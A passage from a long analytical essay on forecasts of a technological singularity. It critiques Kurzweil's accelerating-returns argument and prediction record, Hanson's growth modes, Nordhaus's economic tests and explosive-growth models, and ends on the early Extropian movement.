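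Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, described how the singularity might fail to arrive. In his scenario, ever larger software projects collapse, so customers stop wanting faster hardware that nobody can use properly. Manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails even though physics may allow further progress. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams", and imagined nerds in old people's homes in 2040 asking where the singularity was. So far, AI programs that improve with more computing power have instead increased the demand for advanced chips.

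He then considered what might follow over tens of thousands of years:

- **A Return to MADness:** the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War comes back, perhaps under environmental stress, and destroys civilisation. "MAD" stands for mutual assured destruction.
- **The Golden Age:** population falls peacefully, and everyone enjoys a high standard of living.
- **The Wheel of Time:** civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. Vinge found this much more plausible than the Golden Age, but admitted that people know almost nothing about how such cycles would go.

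Vinge still considered a singularity the most likely outcome barring a catastrophe, and still compared people trying to imagine what lay beyond it to a flatworm trying to imagine opera. He said a singularity would make long-term thinking impractical, but that without one, planning more than fifty years ahead could be very useful. His main worry was that humanity had only one civilisation to learn from and could not risk losing it. He therefore recommended self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, and wanted any major human spaceflight programme to aim first to cut launch costs at least tenfold.

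## Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Vinge thought that superhuman minds would make much of the future impossible to predict. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built early machines for reading print aloud and recognising speech, also compares the singularity to an event horizon, but he has published dates, prices and growth rates for what he expects before and after it. He began forecasting because he had noticed that most inventions fail by coming too early or too late, and he wanted to design products for the world in which he would sell them. He collected data on technology and derived from them what he calls the law of accelerating returns.

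### Progress feeding on progress

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil's law states that as "order", a measure of how well information fits a purpose, increases, the time between important events gets shorter. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that an evolutionary process uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next, as engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so its rate of progress rises exponentially. As the process becomes more effective, people put more resources into it, and the growth rate itself increases. Each method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually exhausts its potential, and a new method takes over. Kurzweil counts biological evolution as one such process and technology as its continuation.

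Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Steady doubling would give nearly 15,000, but his figure is higher because he assumed that the doubling would itself speed up. The problem with the estimate is that nobody has defined a year of progress that covers vaccines, jet engines and the Web, though engineers can count the transistors on a chip.

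In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) applied the law to the history of the universe, which he divided into six epochs. The first four are physics and chemistry, life, brains, and technology. The singularity begins the fifth, in which human intelligence merges with technology, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe.

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the law applied to all technology, but *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) limited it to information technologies. Critics had joked that razors had gone from one blade to two to four, and asked where the eight-blade razors were. He answered that razors were not an information technology, at least not yet. The restriction also excludes airliners, which fly no faster than those of the 1960s.

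But Kurzweil also held that a field comes under the law once it becomes an information technology, and that medicine had just done so. If a field qualifies only after its measures start growing exponentially, no field can count as a counterexample. In medicine, the law may hold for the cost of reading a genome but not for the cost of curing a disease. The cost of reading a unit of DNA roughly halved every year during the Human Genome Project, while the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, which Thorstad cited, fell for decades.

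### Five generations of computer hardware

The better evidence for the law comes from the price of computing. Kurzweil plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. These devices used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts (as in the 1890 American census machines), relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a graph whose vertical axis rises by multiples, but Kurzweil's points curved upwards because the doubling time was shrinking. Speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

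He explained the curve with a small model. Like the weakest version of Moravec's equations, it assumes that computing power grows only in proportion to knowledge, so constant spending on computers gives plain exponential growth. If spending also grows exponentially, the result is a double exponential, the same kind of curve that he favoured in his 2003 discussion with Moravec and Vinge. The general formula he printed is slightly wrong, because its exponent rises only with the square of time. The curve he fitted to the data, however, is a true double exponential. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys and t is the number of centuries since 1900, then

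log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4ᵗ − 11

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

Hardware has fallen behind this curve. The graphics card that passed Moravec's figure for the brain in 2025 performs 5 × 10¹³ operations per second per $1,000, while the formula gives 5 × 10¹⁶ for that year. Kurzweil's figures for dates after 2000 assume that the simple arithmetic of neural networks costs a hundredth as much as ordinary arithmetic, but even with this allowance the card reaches only a tenth of the formula's figure.

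The slowdown matters more than the shortfall. Between 2017 and 2025, the amount of ordinary arithmetic a graphics card could do per dollar rose only about fivefold. It doubled every three to four years, whereas the formula requires a doubling about every eleven months. The cards' special circuits for neural networks improved faster, but anyone whose forecast for 2045 relies on ever shorter doubling times has to explain why growth in the best-known measure has slowed.

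Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to replace it. Manufacturers now stack memory chips, but they still make processors from silicon.

### Milestones since the origin of life

Kurzweil's other main piece of evidence is a chart of important events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long the next event took to arrive. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points lie close to a straight line. Two billion years passed between the first life and the first cells with a nucleus, compared with fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web.

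Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, objected in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium) that a chart of this kind points to the present no matter when someone draws it. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended Kurzweil's line to the right and found that the singularity should already be happening. Kelly added that a chart drawn in 1800 would have shown a singularity in 1800.

The pile-up comes from measuring time backwards from the present. In both of the gaps just mentioned, the second event came about halfway between the first event and the present. Two billion years is about half the age of life, and in 2005 fourteen years was about half the age of the personal computer. Events 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago follow the same pattern, and infinitely many more would fit in before today.

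Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that a line on such a chart should not be extended, and wrote that the chart's only purpose was to show that the major changes had come faster and faster. Forecasting requires a chart with an ordinary time axis, which his book also includes. He also agreed that the singularity is not a discrete event. He had compared it to a black hole because people find it hard to see past the event horizon, where densities are finite. This reply protects his forecasts from Kelly's objection, but it means that the chart he titled "Countdown to Singularity" cannot be used to predict when the singularity will occur.

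The biologist PZ Myers doubted that the chart showed steady acceleration, arguing that Kurzweil had picked many of the early events arbitrarily. Kurzweil had already offered an answer in his book, where he combined fifteen lists of key events from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points formed the same line, but with more scatter.

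Because Kurzweil used fifteen lists, his own choices are unlikely to have created the line. But the authors all lived in modern times and knew far more about recent events than ancient ones, so they share a bias that using many lists does not remove. If an author includes as many events from the last hundred years as from the nine hundred before them, and as many again from the nine thousand before that, the events will fall roughly on a straight line whatever the true pace of change.

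### S-curves and the missing knee

The physicist Theodore Modis sorted the events from these lists into 28 clusters, and Kurzweil printed the result as further support. But Modis argued that nothing in nature keeps growing exponentially and that an S-curve also fits the milestones. He placed the world about halfway up that curve, where change is fastest and is about to slow down.

Kurzweil answers that each technology follows an S-curve but the series of technologies does not. When engineers could no longer make vacuum tubes smaller and cheaper in the 1950s, the pressure to find something better led to transistors. Computing had gone through four such replacements by 2001. Four successes make a fifth plausible, but researchers can only find a replacement that physics allows and that somebody can afford to manufacture. Kurzweil accepts that physics sets a final limit to computing. In 2001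 he thought the world would not approach that limit in the 21st century, but in 2010 he expected the world to reach it late in the century.

Modis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter also attacked Kurzweil's claim that technology is reaching the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. An exponential curve has no knee, because the point where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. A graph of ten doublings looks almost flat for the first six or seven and then turns sharply upwards. If ten more doublings are added and the graph is shrunk to fit the same page, the old bend disappears into the flat part and a new one appears near the right-hand edge. Modis added that if the process follows an S-curve instead, a quantity that has reached the apparent knee will grow only about a hundredfold more.

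In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil conceded that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but in effect he redefined the knee as the point where growth starts to change society. The Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, interested only a few thousand scientists as it grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000. The Internet's growth from 10 million to 80 million was also three doublings, but it changed ordinary life. This is a fair point, but a forecaster can't find this kind of knee on the graph. Kurzweil's date for the singularity therefore depends on a separate argument about how much computing it takes to transform society.

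### What he dates to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil expects a computer to pass a valid Turing test by 2029, meaning that human judges who question it in a typed conversation will be unable to tell it from a person. He has a public bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Kurzweil takes a pass as proof of human-level intelligence, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". The quoted claim is much broader, because a typed conversation does not test whether a machine can nurse a patient or mend a roof.

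The singularity comes sixteen years later. Kurzweil describes it as a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability, and says that the machine intelligence people create in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how he got the date:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
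- The world will then spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. At that price, this adds 10²⁶ calculations per second every year, and Kurzweil allows for as many as 10²⁹.
- All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶, since he assumes ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶. A trillion dollars then adds 10³⁵ a year, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

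Kurzweil expected machines to equal the intelligence of all humanity in the early 2030s, but he did not think this would expand intelligence profoundly enough to count as the singularity. He set the date at 2045, when he expected machines to exceed human intelligence a billionfold. AI Impacts saw no reason to wait that long, since society might already be unrecognisable if factories produced the equivalent of every human brain each year. A billionfold makes some sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should have happened, but that makes 2045 the latest date for the change rather than a prediction of when it will occur.

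AI Impacts also noticed that Kurzweil compares one year's production of computers with all living brains, when he should count all computers in use. The error makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

Reaching 10³⁵ from a starting point between 10²⁶ and 10²⁹ takes twenty to thirty doublings, and Kurzweil's dates leave about thirteen years for them. If each doubling took a year, the world would reach his threshold in the 2050s or 2060s. If each took three and a half years, as for ordinary arithmetic on recent graphics cards, it would get there around 2100 or later, unless spending also rose far above a trillion dollars.

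The calculation covers only hardware, which Kurzweil agrees is not enough. In 2005 he expected the software to come from studying the brain. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and researchers were turning the data into working models of individual brain regions, so he expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts objected that he never measured this progress in a way that would show whether the software would be ready when the hardware was.

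### Merging with machines

Kurzweil expects people to become partly machines, though people often summarise his forecast as machines outpacing humans. He says that "unenhanced" people will be unable to keep up with technical progress after the singularity. Billions of nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, would travel through the capillaries of the brain and communicate with its neurons. They would create virtual reality from inside the nervous system and add to people's memory and powers of thought.

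The biological part of such a mind has a fixed capacity, while Kurzweil expects the artificial part to at least double in power every year. If the two start equal, the biological part makes up about a thousandth of the whole after ten years. Kurzweil still calls the result human, because it grows out of human civilisation and builds on the design of the human brain. "Future machines will be human, even if they are not biological," he wrote. Moravec thought of machines as humanity's children, whereas Kurzweil expects no distinction between human and machine to remain.

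He predicted that superhuman intelligences would seem like devoted servants to those who refuse, and would need only a trivial part of their power to look after them. He expects machines to respect their biological heritage because they will come out of human society and reflect its values. This argument is close to Moravec's claim about inherited values and has the same weakness.

Kurzweil's predicted merger of humans and machines does not follow from the law of accelerating returns. Cheaper computing could lead to superhuman AI before anyone finds a safe way to put billions of robots into a brain, and machines would then outpace humans in the sense that Kurzweil rejects. In 2001 he expected nanobots to be viable by 2030, but as of 2026 brain implants are still electrodes that surgeons place in a small number of patients, mostly to treat illness or paralysis.

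In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his dates of 2029 for human-level intelligence and 2045 for the merger, according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*. In 2005 his account of the software had relied mainly on copying the brain region by region, but by 2024 he gave much more of the credit to neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of data.

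The predicted change also shrank. In Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, Kurzweil said that people would multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The figure in PC Gamer's headline is a millionfold. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, so the smaller change should have come with an earlier date. The date stayed the same, which suggests that it does not depend closely on the calculation.

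### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, criticised the software half of the forecast in a 2011 article with the computer scientist Mark Greaves for MIT's Technology Review. They argued that faster hardware alone would not bring about the singularity by 2045. Somebody would also have to write programs with human-level intelligence, either from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain or from scratch, and they expected neither to come quickly. They described a "complexity brake", in which each discovery about the brain reveals further detail, so researchers need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make the same progress. The neuroscientist David Linden similarly objected that data about the brain may be growing exponentially while insight grows only linearly.

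Kurzweil replied that the design of the brain is far simpler than its wiring. The human genome contains only 30 to 100 million bytes of information after compression, but the brain has about a hundred trillion connections, figures he had already given Kelly in 2006. That is less than one bit for every 100,000 connections, so the genome cannot specify them individually. It must contain rules that the growing brain applies repeatedly, and researchers only need to find those rules. Kurzweil also cited a benchmark for one type of planning problem. Between 1988 and 2003, better algorithms made the problem 43,000 times faster to solve, and better hardware made it about 1,000 times faster.

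The genome argument limits how long the instructions for a brain can be, but short instructions may still be very hard to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet after centuries of study people have not worked out everything about the game. Myers objected that the genome is not a blueprint of the brain. Genes specify proteins, and a working brain develops over years as those proteins and the cells they form interact with one another and with the outside world.

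AI companies have since avoided much of this dispute by training neural networks without the detailed theory of the brain that Allen and Greaves thought would guide such work, and this approach has progressed faster than the two men expected. But Kurzweil did not foresee it in his forecast either. He arrived at a date in the mid-2020s by extrapolating progress in brain scanning, and nobody has complete working models of all the brain's regions. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, his date will have been correct even though his reasoning was largely wrong.

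### How the dated predictions turned out

In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions that he had made for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if it was only a few years from coming true, which he thought close enough because he had made the predictions by decade.

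He was also generous in judging his prediction that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, which he counted as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore music players as pins. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* made the same complaint about his 2005 prediction that computers would disappear by 2010. If small devices such as smartphones count as computers disappearing, that had already happened when he made the prediction.

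In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers grade them as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. One volunteer graded all 172. A second group, from the volunteering website Youtopia, graded more harshly.

Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 from the same book, on which 34 people made 3,078 judgements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results: 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false.

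| Scorer | Year | True or mostly true | False or mostly false | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Youtopia group | 2009 | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% | 10% |

The last row adds up to 101 because of rounding. In Kurzweil's own row, "neither" means partly correct.

Some of the disagreement comes from how scorers divide the text, since four statements that depend on one false assumption can be counted as one error or four. The volunteers may also not have known that some products existed. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the gap between 42 and 86 per cent. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was very poor at assessing himself but an acceptable forecaster, since even 30 per cent is much better than chance for predictions this specific.

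That judgement is difficult to test, because nobody knows how accurate another well-informed person's predictions would have been in 1999. Some of the successful predictions were easy to make. Among those for 2019, the volunteers gave their best mark to the prediction that a human underclass would still exist. They gave nearly as good a mark to a less obvious one, that people would use almost unbreakable encryption while databases recorded practically every move they made.

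Kurzweil's predictions about software have been more accurate than his predictions about hardware. The volunteers agreed unanimously on five of the statements about 2019, all about virtual reality, and rated them all false. One was that phone calls would have three-dimensional images convincing enough to make a caller seem physically present. Kurzweil also wrongly expected nanotube circuits to be common by 2019. But in the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, which happened in 1997, and he was right that neural networks would be in wide use by 2019. His record therefore gives more support to his forecast of capable AI by 2029 than to the merger he forecast for 2045, which depends on tiny machines working inside the brain.

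## Economic growth as a test of the singularity

Kurzweil's best evidence was the falling price of computing. A transformation as large as the one he predicts should also appear in broader measures, such as world population and economic output. In November 1960, the cybernetics pioneer Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in Science. The title gives the date on which their formula for the human population became infinite.

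### The doomsday formula

Biologists often described population growth with an S-curve, since animals in a limited space compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate, so a larger population can cooperate better against nature. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the size of the population. They fitted this model to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

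N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population roughly doubles whenever the time left halves. The three researchers put the uncertainty in the date at five and a half years. The table compares their formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
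| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years the formula underestimated the world population. Stuart Umpleby wrote to Science in 1987 that the population was still ahead of schedule. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that it was still ahead in 1994. Soon afterwards the formula's figure overtook the real population. For early October 2026, five weeks before the predicted doomsday, the formula gives 1.7 trillion people, about two hundred times the real number.

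The formula requires the population to grow by 1.9 per cent a year in 1975, 3.7 per cent in 2000 and 14 per cent in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1 per cent by 2020. It slowed because women had fewer children, about five each on average in the 1960s and a little over two today. Von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended families of just over two children, though they thought society would need a deliberate control mechanism to achieve this. *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the formula's failure to its neglect of finite resources, but food production grew faster than the population, so hunger did not cause the slowdown.

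### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) gave an economic explanation for the hyperbola. His model combines two assumptions. The first is that a population twice as large produces ideas twice as fast, and any number of people can use each idea at once. The second, which goes back to Thomas Malthus, is that better technology leads to more people rather than richer people. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which gives a hyperbola.

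Population estimates by the growth historian Brad DeLong (1998) allow a rough check. Between 1000 and 1500, world population rose from 265 million to 425 million, or 0.09 per cent a year. Between 1900 and 1950, it rose from 1.8 billion to 2.5 billion, or 0.66 per cent a year. The population was about six times as large in the later period and grew about seven times as fast.

Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those that started with larger populations later had faster technological change and population growth. This is better evidence than the curve alone, because many mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

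Kremer's second assumption no longer holds in most of the world. New ideas still raise incomes, but people with higher incomes tend to have fewer children, so better technology no longer brings a matching increase in the number of people having ideas. According to many arguments for explosive growth from AI, machines would restore this link, because a richer economy could build more artificial workers and researchers.

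### Hanson's three growth modes

Robin Hanson, the economist who had criticised Moravec's choice of examples, did not think history followed a single accelerating curve. He divided it into periods of steady exponential growth, separated by rare jumps to a faster rate, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He used estimates of world economic output going back two million years, which DeLong had largely derived from population figures. In the version of the model that Hanson preferred, revised in 2000, the periods have these doubling times:

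| Period | Doubling time | Speed-up over the period before |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| Next period, if the pattern continues | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 144 to 246 times |

If the economy doubled every 2.3 weeks, it would grow almost seven million-fold in a year. Hanson admitted that it was hard to see in much detail how this could happen, but noted that forecasts of farming and industry would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand.

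The forecast depends on only two past transitions, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Hanson found a third ratio by treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier period, but brain size is not a measure of economic output. The doubling time for foraging is based mainly on an estimate that about 10,000 protohumans were alive two million years ago and about four million people when farming began. If the earlier population were 100,000, the doubling time would be about 376,000 years, and the first speed-up would be by a factor of about 400 instead of about 250.

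Changes to the model matter more. When Hanson added four exponentials together, the next doubling time came out between 0.05 and 4 years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), which announced an early version of the work, gave a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), written for a wider audience in IEEE Spectrum, he predicted a doubling time of a week to a month. He based this on a current doubling time of 15 years and a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, but those numbers give three weeks to three months.

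One of the model's predictions has already proved wrong. It puts the midpoint of the slow transition from farming to industry in 2020, when growth should have been halfway between the two rates, doubling output about every twelve and a half years. The world economy has recently grown by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles output in 23 years. The timing of the next transition is even less certain. If the industrial period had lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming did, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. The comparison with brain growth gives 2072, and another way of counting the doublings that Hanson also tried gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

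Hanson's model fits the historical estimates with an average error of 1.7 per cent, against 10 per cent for a hyperbola, but it has eight adjustable numbers where a hyperbola has two or three. *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the much faster growth of the last two centuries could come from either a new growth mode or continuous acceleration. The difference matters because a new mode could begin while growth looked steady.

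### One project or the whole economy

In his 2008 article, Hanson proposed that engineers could start the next period by scanning human brains and running copies of them on computers. The copies would not need to be more intelligent than people. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could do most mental work as well as a person would relieve the economy's main shortage, which is labor. Factories could produce these machines faster than parents can raise children, and the price of the machines would fall as quickly as the price of computing. The larger economy would then spend more on improving computers.

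Yudkowsky, who had called himself an advocate of the intelligence explosion, expected something much more concentrated. He and Hanson debated the question in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky argued that a single project might leave the rest of the world behind, because an AI that could rewrite its own program could use each improvement to find the next, without waiting for other people's inventions. He compared this to human evolution, in which modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species that took over the planet.

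Hanson replied that ability comes mostly from many small pieces of knowledge, which no single project can produce. Firms buy one another's tools and copy one another's successes, so the gains would spread through the economy. Britain industrialised first, for example, but other countries soon learned to do the same.

They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson wanted to forecast from the earlier transitions to farming and industry. Yudkowsky objected that these had left the human brain as it was, so they could not show what happens when the inventing mind also improves. This is a serious objection to Hanson's extrapolation, but it leaves Yudkowsky with few precedents for estimating how fast his own scenario would be. Since then, several companies have developed AI systems of similar ability, and new methods have spread quickly between them, which is closer to what Hanson expected.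 But the debate was mainly about systems that can do nearly all of their own research, which nobody has yet observed.

### Nordhaus's six tests

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, asked which economic statistics would change if a singularity were approaching. He circulated a working paper in 2015 and published the final version as *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021). In the working paper, he defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year, which does not require anything to become infinite.

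The crucial quantity in his model is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital. An elasticity of 1.25 means that if wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of capital, firms use about 12.5 per cent more capital per worker. If the elasticity is above 1 and computers keep improving, production relies more and more on capital. Since the economy can produce more computers but not more workers, growth speeds up. If the elasticity is below 1, the shortage of workers limits growth.

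In one simulation, Nordhaus kept the number of workers constant, set the elasticity at 1.25 and let the productivity of capital rise by 10 per cent a year. Growth accelerated slowly for decades and exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years, although the pace of innovation never changed. The growth rate in his model eventually rises exponentially, so output follows a double exponential, the kind of curve that Kurzweil preferred to a mathematical singularity.

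In Nordhaus's simulation, workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, but by year 80 their wages are growing by 200 per cent a year. Hanson expected wages to fall below what most people need to live on if machines took over every task. Wages rise in Nordhaus's simulation because capital replaces workers only imperfectly, so better machines still make each worker more productive.

Nordhaus's draft applied six tests to American data that end in 2014 or 2015:

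| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Close to 1, and too uncertain to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | Peaked in the 1950s; 1 per cent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Ratio fell slowly from 1960 | Negative |
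| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Rising, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | No sign of it in industries that use information technology | Negative |

Nordhaus estimated how long the two positive trends would take to produce a singularity. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. At its recent rate of increase, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to reach the corresponding level. He also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the products whose prices fall fastest, which would raise overall growth. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, they had shifted slightly away from those products,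 which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Nordhaus tentatively concluded that the singularity was not near. His tests are good evidence that computers had not started an economic explosion by 2015. His projected dates are much weaker evidence. He got them by extending straight lines, which he called a primitive exercise, and a singularity is by definition a break in such trends. In Hanson's 2008 scenario, the economy doubles within a year only three years after growth first looks unusual, so a trend measured before growth looked unusual would give no useful date.

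### The case for explosive growth, and the bottlenecks

Many economists who model AI call growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30 per cent a year. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), explains that standard growth models typically predict such growth if capital can replace labour very effectively. More capital produces more output, which pays for more capital, and with AI the new capital can do the work of people.

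*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies this to factories and buildings. At present, adding machines without more people to run them brings diminishing returns. If human-level AI and dextrous robots could replace almost all skilled labour, that limit would largely disappear. AI systems could speed up the change by designing the robots and directing the human workers who build the first ones. The paper measures industrial growth by the quantity of physical goods, because entirely new products make output statistics hard to interpret.

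Published forecasts differ enormously. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects several of them:

- The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that growth could reach 30 per cent a year by the end of the decade, which would double output in under three years.
- In a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, machines take over all work within twenty years, and growth climbs from about 2 to 18 per cent.
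- Estimates by the economist Daron Acemoglu imply that AI adds only about 0.12 percentage points a year. Added to a trend of 2.07 per cent, this would shorten the doubling time from 34 years to 32.

The main reason for the gap is how much work each forecaster expects machines to take over, and how soon.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that the explosive models depend on "knife-edge" conditions. If machines do all the work, capital follows the kind of power-law equation that Ord examined, so an exponent slightly above 1 leads to infinity and one slightly below 1 leads to a falling growth rate.

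This is a strong objection to forecasts of infinite output but, like Ord's argument about generation times, a weaker one to forecasts of very fast growth. Even with an exponent of 0.9, capital that starts growing at 10 per cent a year increases 1,024-fold in the first century, compared with about nineteenfold at a steady 3 per cent a year.

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti challenge predictions of rapid growth more directly. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports their argument that "weak links", tasks that remain hard to improve and that other tasks cannot easily replace, slow the economy down even when AI automates both production and research. For example, if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half and tasks accounting for half of all costs become free, output only doubles.

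Weak links stop limiting growth if machines can eventually do those tasks as well. In the network model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, a growth singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that can do almost everything, though they only have to match people at a reasonable price. If machines could discover new physics but not install pipes, a shortage of plumbers could still limit growth.

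### Growth and productivity up to 2026

*Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, updates Nordhaus's approach with more recent American data. It keeps three of his six tests and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. It drops the ratio of capital to output because explosive growth might push the ratio either way. The ratio could rise if machines accumulate before they raise output much, then fall if each machine later produces far more. Nordhaus's negative result on that test is therefore less informative.

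For each of twelve indicators, the lab estimates how much the figure would normally vary, based on data up to 2019. A value in the top 5 per cent of that range counts as strong evidence of a transformation, and one in the next 15 per cent as mild evidence. On 1 July 2026, the results were:

- **Strong evidence:** capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in business assets.
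- **Mild evidence:** real interest rates, electricity generation, the share of information equipment in all business equipment, and software's share of the combined value of software and research.
- **Neutral:** output growth, labour productivity growth, total factor productivity growth (growth that extra labour and capital do not explain), energy use, and two measures of how much of the price of goods ultimately goes to owners of capital.

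The lab saw "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. Of its twelve indicators, two gave strong results and four gave mild ones, whereas chance alone would produce fewer than one strong result and about two mild ones on average. But the lab compares each indicator with its level in 2010, so a trend that has simply continued since then also counts as evidence. Both strong results come from such trends, and Nordhaus had already found capital's share rising in data that ended before today's AI systems existed.

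Output and productivity are the most direct tests, and neither has departed from its recent pattern. This counts against the view that an economic singularity was already under way by mid-2026. It is much weaker evidence about the future, because firms can take years to reorganise around a new technology. Yudkowsky does not expect these statistics to give any warning. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes his prediction that growth will stay at 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone.

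## The movement that carried the idea into AI laboratories

Yudkowsky now expects AI to kill everyone, but as a teenager in the 1990s he wanted the singularity to come as soon as possible and argued for it on the Extropians' mailing list. Members of that list turned an idea from a few essays into an organised cause, which later brought together some of the founders and funders of today's leading AI companies.

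### The Extropians

Max O'Connor, a British philosopher who had moved to California, and Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, founded the journal Extropy in 1988. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, they chose "extropy", the opposite of entropy, to stand for longer lives, greater human powers, expansion into space and order that arises without anyone imposing it. O'Connor renamed himself Max More to remind himself to keep improving. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the journal's 17 issues, lists More's review of Moravec's *Mind Children* in the second issue.

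By the time More and Bell founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, the community had grown from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred, according to *The Subculture*. The institute started its mailing list in 1991, and its own records show conferences from 1994. The Observer (1995) described Extropian T-shirts, a special handshake and the greeting "Upward and Outward!"

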